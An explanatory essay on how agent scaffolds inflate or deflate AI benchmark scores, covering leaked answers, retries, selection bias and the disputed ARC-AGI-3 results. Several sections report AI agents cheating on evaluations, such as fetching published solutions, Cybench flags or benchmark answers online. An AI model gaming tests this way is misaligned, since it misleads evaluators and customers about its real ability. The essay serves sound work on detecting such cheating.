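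The search also covers only the changes that someone thought of. HAL's specialist scaffold for CORE-Bench was a reasonable design, and even many small repairs to it might not have produced the 36 points that Opus 4.5 gained under Claude Code. The search also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Qwen3.5-4B's score under Codex might have stayed at 3.8% through many changes to the prompt, but training on 293 tasks raised it to 26.4%. In a misuse evaluation of an open model, an attacker can do that training too.

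Repeated attempts can also reveal hidden ability. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. GPT-4o under AIDE won medals in 8.7% of MLE-bench contests with one attempt and 17.0% with six, so the one-attempt score missed about half of the contests in which it could win a medal within six attempts. If a model solves a task once in twenty attempts without cheating, it is capable of the task, and a better scaffold may help it succeed more often.

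Failure in all twenty attempts is stronger evidence of a limit, but only under that scaffold. If the shell hangs every time, more attempts won't help. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares models under optimised scaffolds with stronger reference systems on two kinds of task. On tasks where the model works from a fixed input, optimisation often raised the one-attempt score considerably, but the stronger systems stayed ahead when both had many attempts, which suggests a real difference between the models. On tasks where the agent gathers information as it goes, the optimised scaffolds kept much closer to the stronger systems, probably because better tools let the model find evidence it had never seen. Most agent benchmarks are of this second kind, so a flat score on them is particularly weak evidence that the model has reached its limit.

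## Detecting scores that are too high because of the scaffold

Most fixes for a scaffold that makes scores too low give the agent more help, such as a web browser or a few worked examples. This help can reveal ability the model already had, but it can also give the model the answers.

A score is too high for both the agent and the model if the scaffold supplies something that would be missing in real use, such as the solution to a test task. A scaffold can also add real ability, such as a better way to search code. Customers will get that ability too, so the score is right for the agent and misleads only when someone credits it to the model alone.

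On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% under Codex and 78.2% under Terminus 2. If Codex contains no benchmark answers, a company that buys it can expect somewhat better results on similar work than it would get with Terminus 2. Printing the scaffold's name beside the score is enough to stop readers from crediting the extra five points to the model, but it doesn't correct a score that includes leaked answers.

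To tell leaked help from real help, it is useful to ask whether the help would still be there for a task that someone wrote this morning. A routine for searching code would still work, but a stored solution would be useless. An evaluator can therefore test for leaks by changing the tasks. Let B be the score on the original tasks, and B′ the score on new tasks of the same kind, or on the old ones with different names, values and expected answers. For a suspect scaffold H and a scaffold H₀ that is known to be clean,

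excess = [B(M, H) − B′(M, H)] − [B(M, H₀) − B′(M, H₀)]

Suppose changing the tasks lowers a model's score from 80% to 60% under the suspect scaffold and from 62% to 57% under the clean one. The five-point drop under the clean scaffold may mean that the model memorised some of the original tasks or that the changed tasks are harder. The suspect scaffold would be responsible for the other 15 points of its 20-point drop. Combining four scores doubles the noise of a single score, so a slightly larger drop under the suspect scaffold is not evidence of a leak.

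### Answers and test tasks inside the scaffold

Developers often put a few worked examples into a prompt to show the model what a good attempt looks like, which is called few-shot prompting. TAU-bench's official code repository includes a scaffold that does this and loads its examples for the airline tasks from a file.

Kapoor and colleagues originally ran TAU-bench under this scaffold for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). After spending about $1,000 on the runs, they searched 550 trajectories from 12 model settings with Docent, a tool that uses language models to look for chosen kinds of behaviour in large numbers of trajectories. They found that the example file the models had been reading contained tasks from the test set. The HAL team withdrew every result from the scaffold and kept only the TAU-bench results from its own general scaffold.

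The team calls the withdrawn scores meaningless. It did not measure how much the leak had raised them, which would have required another set of runs with clean examples. Scores on the tasks missing from the file may have been nearly right, but withdrawing those too was safer, because all the tasks concern the same airline and a worked example of one could help with another.

No one could have found the leak from the final score alone, so Kapoor and colleagues conclude that automated log analysis is essential. But a program that compared the example file with the list of test tasks would have found it in seconds, before anyone paid for a run. The same program should check everything else that goes into the prompt, including instruction files and stored memories. It should check the prompts as the model receives them, because a scaffold can add text that isn't in its repository.

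Leaked answers have also reached a public leaderboard through agents that companies submitted. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* describes three cases. In one, OpenBlock's agent OB-1 contained encrypted solutions in its program file. Terminal-Bench removed it from the leaderboard, and the company has apologised publicly. In another, QuantFlow's agent Pilot uploaded each task's folder of tests as part of its setup. QuantFlow said this was an accident caused by the way it had adapted its internal test code. Terminal-Bench removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit.

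The third case involves ForgeCode, whose agent starts by writing a file of standing instructions for itself. In several attempts, the agent downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it into this file. Terminal-Bench gave those attempts a score of zero but kept the entry. It lists the case as cheating, which it defines as a submitter altering the benchmark to gain an advantage or giving the agent information about particular tasks, but a zero is its penalty for reward hacking, in which the model itself exploits a loophole. The milder penalty seems reasonable if ForgeCode's developers did not intend the agent to fetch solutions, although their intent does not affect how wrong the score is for a reader of the leaderboard.

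A text comparison would have caught the uploaded tests but not the encrypted solutions. Reading logs may not work either, because a program that already holds a solution could produce a trajectory that looks like ordinary work. The evaluator can run the agent on altered tasks, for which the stored solutions are wrong, or replace the model with a much weaker one. If the agent still solves most of the hard tasks with the weaker model, the solutions are probably not coming from the model. For both tests, the evaluator must be able to run the agent independently and choose its model.

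### Tools that reach the benchmark's solutions

A scaffold that contains no answers can still give the agent a tool that finds them. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in HAL's logs in which an agent working on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, found the official answer online. Some agents found it in the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, and others in papers. HAL had used the public test set for this benchmark, not the private one used for the official leaderboard.

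Han, Mankikar and colleagues name this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They define search-time contamination as a search returning a source that contains the test question, or a near copy of it, together with its answer. The agent can then copy the answer instead of working it out.

An agent that finds an answer on an ordinary page about the subject, such as an airline's list of baggage fees, is using its search tool as intended, and a customer would be glad to get the answer quickly. The lookup is a fault when the page exists only because someone put the question into a benchmark, since no such page will exist for a customer's own question. The boundary is less clear for programming tasks, because the fix for an old bug is on the web whether or not a benchmark includes the bug. But a company can't download the fix for its own new bug, so the Center for AI Safety was right to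 treat such lookups as a fault when it blocked GitHub on SWE-bench Pro.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for this behaviour in its past evaluations, using an AI tool it built to search trajectories for cheating. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, which has 40 computer security exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag, and people have published solutions to some of the exercises. NIST found three instances in which GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a task, and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the agent downloaded a write-up of the exercise and submitted the flag it contained.

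The tool found no such instance for nine other models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. These counts don't give each model's rate of cheating, because the number of attempts per task varied between models. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. NIST warns that the problem may grow if more capable models are better at finding new ways to cheat.

Even three copied answers could matter for a score. If a model attempts each of the 40 tasks once and passes 30, three of them by copying the answer, its reported score is 75%. Counting those three as failures lowers it to 67.5%. Its score without copying lies between the two, because the model might have solved some of the three tasks by itself. Terminal-Bench gives such attempts a score of zero, which discourages agent developers from allowing them but may underestimate the agent. Blocking the source of the answers and running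 those tasks again gives a better estimate of the agent's ability.

Evaluators can miss rare cases if they read only a few trajectories. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks and passes 250, five of them by copying the answer. Someone who reads 20 trajectories at random has an 82% chance of seeing none of the five. Reading 20 successful attempts instead reduces this to 66%. NIST says that spot checks may be too few to catch infrequent cheating, and recommends AI tools that can read every trajectory.

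Terminal-Bench now requires submitters to provide the trajectory of every successful attempt, and an AI agent judges each one. Submitters can challenge its findings, and the team plans to publish the judge so that submitters can check their entries before uploading them. This will help honest developers find accidental leaks, but others could adjust their agents until the judge no longer flags their runs. The leaderboard's maintainers could reduce this risk by also reading a random sample of trajectories themselves.

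An evaluator can start by searching the agent's logs for the benchmark's name, the addresses that host its data and solutions, and web searches that contain long phrases from the task. The evaluator can then block those addresses and rerun the tasks that the agent passed, along with some it failed. Cutting off the internet entirely is a poorer test, because the agent may lose documentation and software that it would have in real use.

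### Prompts and workflows tuned on the test tasks

A scaffold can fit a benchmark too closely without containing any of its answers. Suppose a developer runs an agent on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, reads the failures, and adds an instruction to check for an unusual setting that breaks four of the tasks. The agent may then score 4.5 points higher on the benchmark, but it will be little better for customers if they rarely have this setting.

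Most scaffold developers learn from failures in this way, and many of the lessons are useful elsewhere. In March 2026, ForgeCode announced a score of 78.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, after fixing seven kinds of failure. It argued that the work had generalised across models and had not overfitted to one run. But a scaffold tuned on the test tasks could raise every model's score, because every model attempts the same tasks. A gain on tasks the developers had never examined would be much better evidence against overfitting.

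*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) argues that many agent benchmarks lack an adequate set of held-out tasks, and that some have none. Agent developers can then take shortcuts without intending to. The tasks a benchmark should hold back depend on how general the developer claims the agent is. Unseen Python bugs may be enough for an agent that only repairs Python programs. If the developer says the agent can do any technical work on a computer, the benchmark should also hold back whole kinds of work.

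One experiment in the paper shows how to separate tuning from testing. It uses HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia page. A program used 100 training questions to choose the worked examples and other settings, aiming for high accuracy and a short prompt. The final scores came from 200 different questions. Compared with the usual settings of DSPy, a framework for building such prompts, the new prompts cost 53% less to run with GPT-3.5 and 41% less with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. These worked examples serve the same purpose as those in TAU-bench's file, but they come from questions that do not count towards the score.

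An evaluator can look for tuning in an open scaffold by reading its prompts for advice about file names, libraries or output formats that occur in the benchmark but rarely elsewhere. The change history may also show that a developer added an instruction just after a failed run. Neither sign proves that the score is too high, since the advice may be useful in general. The evaluator can test whether it is by applying the excess formula above, using fresh tasks to measure B′. Each set of fresh tasks works only for a while, because a developer who changes the scaffold in response to the score has started tuning on those tasks too.

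### Retries, hidden graders and undisclosed attempts

Extra attempts raise a score even if each attempt is no better than before. If every attempt at a task independently has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 1 − 0.216 = 0.784

or about 78%. An agent that has to submit one final answer gets the full 78% only if it can recognise a correct attempt.

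| What the scaffold does with up to three attempts | Chance of a correct submission |
|---|---|
| Submits one at random | 40% |
| Retries until tests written by the agent pass | 66% |
| Retries until the hidden grader passes | 78% |

The 66% figure holds if the agent's own tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The tests then reject 45% of all attempts, so the chance of success is 0.4 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45²) = 0.66. A customer's agent can also write tests and try again, so customers would get this gain too, though it costs more. They would not get a gain that comes from the hidden grader, because no grader with the right answers exists for a customer's own bug.

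Researchers can still publish the 78% if they call it pass@3 and don't compare it with another agent's score from one attempt. But they can't calculate pass@3 from the average pass rate. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 10% chance of solving each task in the other half. Its average pass rate is again 40%, but it would solve only about 62% of the tasks at least once in three attempts.

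A scaffold can also repeat attempts under a rule that looks like ordinary error handling. Suppose 40% of attempts succeed, 30% give a wrong answer, and 30% run out of context before giving one. If the scaffold restarts every attempt that runs out of context until it gets an answer, the score rises from 40% to 40/70, or 57%. Mavrin disclosed such a rule for gpt-oss-20b, but a results table that omits it would make the model appear to succeed on the first attempt much more often than it does.

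Longer time limits have a similar effect. In September 2025, before the case of the encrypted solutions, OB-1 reached the top of Terminal-Bench's leaderboard with a limit of 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks then had a limit of five minutes. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the change gave the agent more time on 75 tasks and less on three. The maintainers thought OpenBlock had acted in good faith, and replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted. The extra time had made the comparison unfair, but it was not the reason OB-1 came first, since OB-1 again had the highest score with the correct limits.

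Complete logs can reveal undisclosed attempts. The evaluator can check how often the agent restarted the original task with an empty record, and whether the grader ran before the final submission. Scoring only the first attempt at each task then shows how much the later attempts added to the score. Discarded attempts are harder to find because they may not be in the published logs. The model provider's bill is a useful check because it includes the tokens from those attempts. Terminal-Bench's rule about trajectories covers only successful attempts, so it is better suited to finding leaked answers than discarded failures.

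### Simple retries as a baseline

Even when a developer discloses everything, a complicated scaffold may score high because it calls the model repeatedly, not because of its design. *AI Agents That Matter* tested this by comparing three published agents with some very simple methods on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems.

The published agents all run the model's code on example tests that come with the problem, then respond to failures in different ways. LDB debugs the code, Reflexion has the model reflect on what went wrong, and LATS explores alternative solutions. The simple methods use the same example tests but only to decide whether to call a model again:

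- Retry calls the same model up to five times at temperature zero. This can help because the output still varies a little.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5, so that later attempts differ more.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4.

The researchers ran each agent and method five times and found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best of the published agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Escalation was more accurate than the GPT-3.5 version of LDB and cost less than half as much. *AI Agents That Matter* found no paper that had compared an agent with retry, warming or escalation on this benchmark. Readers of the agent papers therefore could not tell whether planning and reflection improved accuracy more than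 repeated calls would.

A scaffold can call a model far more than five times. The share of problems solved by AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and to over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the ten answers the system selected was correct. Because extra computing alone can raise scores this much, readers can learn little about a scaffold's design from a record score unless its cost is also reported.

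HumanEval problems are short and come with tests, so they are ideal for retrying. In a large program without tests, an agent cannot easily detect that an attempt has failed, so the results may not carry over. *AI Agents That Matter* accepts that planning and reflection may help on harder tasks, such as SWE-bench. It also notes that OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason during training, did better than GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even for the same amount of computing. The models in the experiment are also several generations old.

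The method is still worth copying. To test whether a complex scaffold's design improves its score, an evaluator can give a minimal scaffold the same model and the same budget per task, and let it retry until its own tests pass or the budget runs out. If the complex scaffold costs $3 per task and the minimal one costs $1 per attempt, the minimal scaffold gets up to three attempts. If the two then score about the same, the complex scaffold's lead over a single attempt came from spending more.

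### What openness exposes and what it gives away

Anyone can search an open scaffold for stored answers, read its prompts and count its retries. They can also run it on new tasks or with a weaker model. Encrypted solutions would be easy to notice in public source code, so a developer who wanted to hide answers would probably not publish the code.

However, publishing a scaffold helps only if someone checks it. TAU-bench's example file was in the benchmark's official repository, where anyone could have compared it with the test tasks, but the HAL team discovered the problem only after paying for a full set of runs. Evaluators should therefore not assume that others have checked a scaffold just because it is public, official or widely used.

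When a scaffold is open, model developers can also train their models with it. Any resulting improvement is real for people who use that scaffold, even if it doesn't carry over to other scaffolds. Training on the benchmark's tasks is worse, because much of the improvement may disappear when the tasks change.

Such training can happen by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3 for copies of benchmark problems. They found exact copies of half the problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and at least one equivalent problem, often in different words, for 78% of those from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Developers usually filter training data for matching runs of words, which misses rewritten versions. Adding such versions to the training data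 raised benchmark scores. Neither benchmark requires an agent, so the figures don't show how common the problem is for agent tasks, but public agent tasks can spread across the web in the same way.

The contamination comes from the tasks, so keeping the scaffold secret would not solve it. It would be better to publish the scaffold with its prompts and settings, publish some of the tasks as examples, and keep the rest private for the final score. Outsiders could then inspect the scaffold but not the private tasks, so the benchmark's owner should have independent reviewers check those for errors in the grader. Testing a model through its provider's service also exposes the private tasks to the provider. The owner should get the provider to agree not to train on them, and should replace some of them from time to time in case it does.

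## Selecting and reporting the best available setup

For its first results on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, OpenAI ran GPT-4o under several open scaffolds that had done well on the original benchmark (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It reported the highest score, which was 33.2% with Agentless. OpenAI was using the benchmark to judge how far its models could work on their own, so it was worried about underestimating them.

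The post also shows how widely one model's scores could vary with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks under an early scaffold based on text retrieval and 28.3% under one called CodeR. These scores come from the public leaderboard and are for a different model and benchmark from the 33.2% score.

OpenAI ran each scaffold once with default or documented settings and warned that its results might differ from the leaderboard's. Another published score for GPT-4o under Agentless is 38.8%, perhaps because of a newer release or better settings. So even OpenAI's best score was probably lower than that model could achieve with that scaffold.

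### What a 2026 launch table discloses

Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with an older OpenAI model, three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on dozens of benchmarks. According to a general note, each score is the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its API, and says the results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

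The post is less specific about scaffolds than the 2024 post. It lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 57.9% for Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 52.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.1% for Gemini, without naming the scaffold used for any of them. When Li and colleagues ran 63 tasks from this version, Astra's score ranged from 49.2% to 60.3% across scaffolds. Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 could easily come from the choice of scaffold.

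Footnotes give more detail about some of the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What OpenAI discloses | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra ran under OpenAI's own scaffold, with two settings changed | That the other scores in the row come from a different scaffold |
| FrontierCode | Astra received an extra instruction, similar to one in Codex, to keep its code clean and avoid needless test files | Whether the other models received it |
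| ExploitGym | Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had no six-hour time limit | Whether the Claude models had one |
| OSWorld 2.0 | The Claude models ran with the official settings, without the changes to tasks and grading that Anthropic made in its own tests | Which scaffold each model used |

None of these footnotes covers Gemini. The OSWorld 2.0 footnote also means readers can't compare OpenAI's figures with those in Anthropic's system card (the technical report that comes with a model), because Anthropic changed the test.

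OpenAI does use a common scaffold when it compares companies' models on safety. For a test of harmful mistakes in computer use, it ran every model under a generic scaffold, without Codex's extra protections, and called this a fair comparison. It could also have added a row of generic-scaffold scores for the coding benchmarks.

Budgets can distort a comparison even between two models from the same company. On a set of recent software flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. A footnote calls the 5.5% an artefact of a 300-turn limit and gives 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's using the first figure and about three and a half times using the second. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI changed the 5.5% in the table to 11.5% after publication, one of five figures that Fortune found it had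 altered. Saying what changed would take a company very little effort, and an executive at the data company Snorkel AI suggested to Fortune that companies should have to do so when they revise a published score.

### How choosing the highest score inflates it

Suppose an evaluator tests five setups on 100 tasks, and each setup has a true pass rate of 50%. The standard error of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

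If an evaluator tests five setups that each really solve 50% of tasks, some will score above 50% by luck, and the evaluator reports the highest score. If the errors are independent, that score is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 5 percentage points, the evaluator will report about 55.8% on average.

The error grows with the number of setups and shrinks with the number of tasks. For equally good setups with a true pass rate of 50%, the average overstatement is:

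| Setups tried | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.2 points |

In practice the setups attempt the same tasks, so their errors aren't independent and the overstatement is smaller. If the 100 tasks happen to be easy, every score rises, but this doesn't help one setup beat another. Only the tasks on which the setups disagree can decide which comes first. If any two of the setups disagree on a share f of n tasks, the overstatement is roughly

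c × √(f / 2n)

where c depends on the number of setups and is 1.16 for five. Independent scores at 50% correspond to f = 50%, which gives 5.8 points again. At the 13% that *What Does a Harness Buy?* found for a change of scaffold, the overstatement for five setups on 100 tasks is 3.0 points.

The inflation is smaller still if one setup is much better than the rest. A setup that leads by 15 points will usually win whether it was lucky or not, so its score is only slightly inflated. The inflation is largest when an evaluator tries many small variations on one prompt, all about equally good, and reports the top score.

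To remove the bias, the evaluator can choose the setup using development tasks and then score it once on held-out tasks. The chosen setup may have won by luck and may not be the best of the five, but its held-out score will be an unbiased estimate of its performance because luck on the development tasks doesn't affect that score. The held-out score has to be final, since trying a sixth setup on the same tasks would make them part of the selection.

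Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise. If 75 of 100 tasks are used for development and 25 for the final score, its standard error is 10 points, which may be larger than the bias from choosing and scoring a setup on the same tasks. When a benchmark is this small, an evaluator can run the winning setup again on all the tasks and report only the new run. The new score doesn't include the luck of the first run, but it may still benefit from prompts that happen to suit those tasks.

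Selection also biases a comparison if developers try more setups for one model than for another. Suppose two models are equally good, and a developer reports the best of ten setups for its own model and a single run for its competitor's. With 100 tasks and independent errors, the developer's model will appear to lead by 7.7 points on average. Held-out tasks would remove this false lead. But a longer search can also find a setup that really is better, and held-out tasks wouldn't correct for that, so the developer also needs to put the same effort into each model or state how much it put into each.

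### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched the model, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with what it calls the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Both are agent scaffolds in the sense used here. ARC Prize ran the model once at each of six levels of reasoning effort under each scaffold. Some of the scores and costs were:

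| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The scaffolds differ in how much earlier work they keep in the model's context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this difference was discovered in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. ARC Prize's official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move in a game. It kept the past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

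OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and summarised old messages (compaction) instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each change. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter uses the same two features for Astra.

Neither feature contains information about the games, so a customer with a new task would have them too. Scaffolds written for particular games can fail on others. The news site The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game under a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's unpublished "Semi-Private" games, so a scaffold tuned to the public games would probably have done badly on them.

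Under the Standard scaffold, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. Without private reasoning, the model may have put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which this scaffold keeps. Reading the notes from both runs would be a good way to check. Chance may also have contributed, since ARC Prize ran each combination only once.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the "apples-to-apples" figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and must decide for itself what to write down. It also believes a future generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games this way. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so a test without them measures a model few people use. Both positions are reasonable because the scores serve different purposes. A developer who plans to use OpenAI's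 API with both features on will learn more from the 99.9% score, but can't use it to compare Astra with another company's model.

A shared interface may also put some models at a disadvantage. The Decoder reports that the July dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, the official scores of 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 were less comparable than they looked.

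ARC Prize presents Astra's two scores together in the first line of its summary and publishes all twelve results. In OpenAI's launch table, the row for ARC-AGI-3 reads 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, and the scaffold appears only in a footnote about Astra. The gap between Astra and Sol then splits into a difference between models and a difference between scaffolds:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

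The improvement under the same scaffold is still very large, but about 40% of the gap in the table comes from the change of scaffold. Many news outlets repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% figures as if they came from the same test. The Next Web acknowledged that its launch coverage had done so.

The 99.9% is also the highest of six scores under the Provider Adapter, which average 98.3%. The Next Web reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort run. The final version uses the score from the high-effort run. The difference is too small to matter here, but on a benchmark with mid-range scores, taking the best of six single runs could add several points.

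According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a short testing window left time for only one level of effort on ARC-AGI-3, so a single Opus 5 run is being compared with the best of twelve for Astra. Opus 5 may also gain as much from a better scaffold as Astra did. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 under its own scaffold, and The Next Web mentions an Nvidia scaffold with which Opus 5 cleared every level. ARC Prize hasn't published the games behind the 30.2%, so Strands presumably used the public ones, where tuning is possible. Even so, OpenAI's table doesn't show that Astra would lead Opus 5 by 70 points if both had their best setup.

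### What later models scored

Newer models now have both Standard and Provider Adapter scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a December news report, gives Standard scores for three of them. The Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
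| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize does not name the scaffold behind Fable 5.2's listed score of 97.7%, but the score is far above the model's Standard result, so it almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter.

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points under the Standard scaffold and trails it by 2.3 under the Provider Adapter. The second gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because all four Provider Adapter scores are close to 100% and each comes from a single run. The games have become too easy to separate the best models when they can keep their reasoning. Scores under the Standard scaffold still differ by more than 30 points, but they partly measure how well a model takes notes.

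ARC Prize said in September that it would report both results and label them clearly. However, its results table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 that doesn't identify the scaffold. The column lists 30.16% for Opus 5 from July and 97.72% for Fable 5.2 from November. Readers may credit Anthropic's newer model with the whole 67-point gain, although an unknown part of it comes from the new scaffold. Putting the two kinds of result in separate columns would prevent this confusion.

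ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but each of Astra's twelve runs cost more than $17,000 at list prices. ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception. If it stopped an earlier model at the limit but let Astra continue, the two models' Standard scores would also reflect different budgets.

### Labels for openness and tools

A leaderboard that accepts every kind of agent can still help readers compare similar agents if it labels each entry. AstaBench, a set of scientific research tasks that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses two labels.

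The first is for openness and has four levels. At the most open level, both the agent's code and the model's weights are public. At the second, the code is public but the model is closed. At the third, the agent is closed but has an API, so an outsider can rerun a whole benchmark automatically. At the fourth, people can use the agent only through a website or app.

The second label describes an agent's tools. An agent has standard tooling if it uses only the tools that come with the benchmark. It has a custom interface if it uses its own tools to reach the same material under the same restrictions. For example, a literature-search agent might use its own program to search the benchmark's collection of papers while respecting the benchmark's cut-off date. Any other agent counts as fully custom.

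These labels would have helped with some of the earlier cases. An agent that searches the open web would count as fully custom, so a reader would know not to compare it directly with one that searches a fixed collection. But the labels probably wouldn't separate Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, because both scaffolds have public code around a closed model and the Provider Adapter adds no tools for playing the games. A third label for context management, with the values "same for all models" and "chosen by the provider", would separate them.

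SWE-bench uses the simpler method of keeping two leaderboards, one for models run with mini-SWE-agent and one for systems of any design, including those that make several attempts and review them. A model can appear on both, and readers can choose the one that fits their question.

### A report line with two scores

An evaluator can do the same for a single model by publishing its score under a fixed open scaffold next to its score under the best setup. A complete line for an invented model might read:

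Suppose an evaluator tests a dated snapshot of Model X on 300 held-out tasks, with one attempt at each. The model scores 58.0% with a fixed open scaffold, mini-SWE-agent (95% interval 52.4–63.6%). It scores 65.0% with the best setup found, the developer's own agent at high effort (95% interval 59.6–70.4%), a difference of 7.0 points (95% interval 2.7–11.3). The report gives the release and commit of mini-SWE-agent and the version of the developer's agent. The evaluator tries six setups, chooses the best on 100 separate development tasks, and publishes all six scores. The budget is at most $4 and 60 minutes per attempt, plus $1,900 and five working days for the search. The fixed scaffold, all prompts and settings written by the evaluator, and the trajectories from both runs are public, but the developer's agent is not.

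Other laboratories can reproduce the score from an open-source scaffold and compare their own models with it. The score from the best available setup is the better estimate of what the model can do, which a safety evaluator needs. A reader who sees both scores can tell how much the choice of setup matters for this model.

The difference has its own interval because the two scores come from the same tasks. The separate intervals overlap, and a reader might conclude that the setups could be equally good. But suppose the best setup solved 33 tasks that the fixed scaffold failed, and failed 12 that the fixed scaffold solved. They disagree on 45 of the 300 tasks, so f = 0.15, and the difference d is 21/300 = 0.07. The standard error of the difference is then

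√[(f − d²) / n] = √[(0.15 − 0.0049) / 300] = 0.022

or 2.2 points. A 95% interval extends about twice this far on either side of 7.0 and excludes zero. The best setup is therefore very likely better than the fixed scaffold on tasks of this kind, though the gap could be as small as three points. An evaluator can calculate this interval only by keeping the result for each task.

The reported number of setups should include every combination the evaluator scored, so one scaffold at three levels of effort counts as three. Publishing the development scores of the losing setups also helps readers see how much the result depends on the choice of setup. Suppose the best of six setups scored 65%. If the other five scored between 62% and 64%, the choice doesn't matter much, and small changes may not improve the score much further. If the other five scored 50%, there may be other good setups that the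 evaluator hasn't tried.

The search budget matters as much as the budget per attempt. Five days of searching is a modest effort for a frontier model, and an attacker or a large customer could spend months. A table of several models should list the search budget for each, and if it compares their best setups, the evaluator should give every model the same search budget.

The extra score doesn't have to cost much. At ARC Prize's prices, the two runs behind Astra's headline scores cost about $45,000, while all twelve cost about $359,000. An evaluator who can't afford full runs at every effort level could use a few development tasks to choose the level, then pay for one full run under each scaffold.

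### When the best setup is closed

The more closed a setup is, the less outsiders can check. They can buy a commercial product and run it on the public tasks, or on new ones that its developer has never seen. But they can't read its prompts, and the vendor may have changed the product since the published run, so the evaluator should give the exact version. If an agent exists only inside a company, outsiders have to rely on the trajectories and output files that the company releases. Some of OpenAI's launch scores are hard to check because they come from a research environment that customers can't use.

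ARC Prize's Provider Adapter is easier to check, although it depends on a closed model. The code is public, and The Next Web notes that any developer can use the same API features. ARC Prize also publishes replays of every game. Outsiders can therefore repeat the test, but they can't read the reasoning that the adapter carries from one move to the next, because OpenAI hides it.

An open setup that scores about as high as a closed one makes the closed setup's score more believable, as Mavrin's rebuilt scaffold did for gpt-oss-20b. It may also make the closed setup unnecessary. According to Faisal, the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 in the 2026 ARC Prize competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline. The competition uses its own private games, so this score isn't directly comparable with Astra's.

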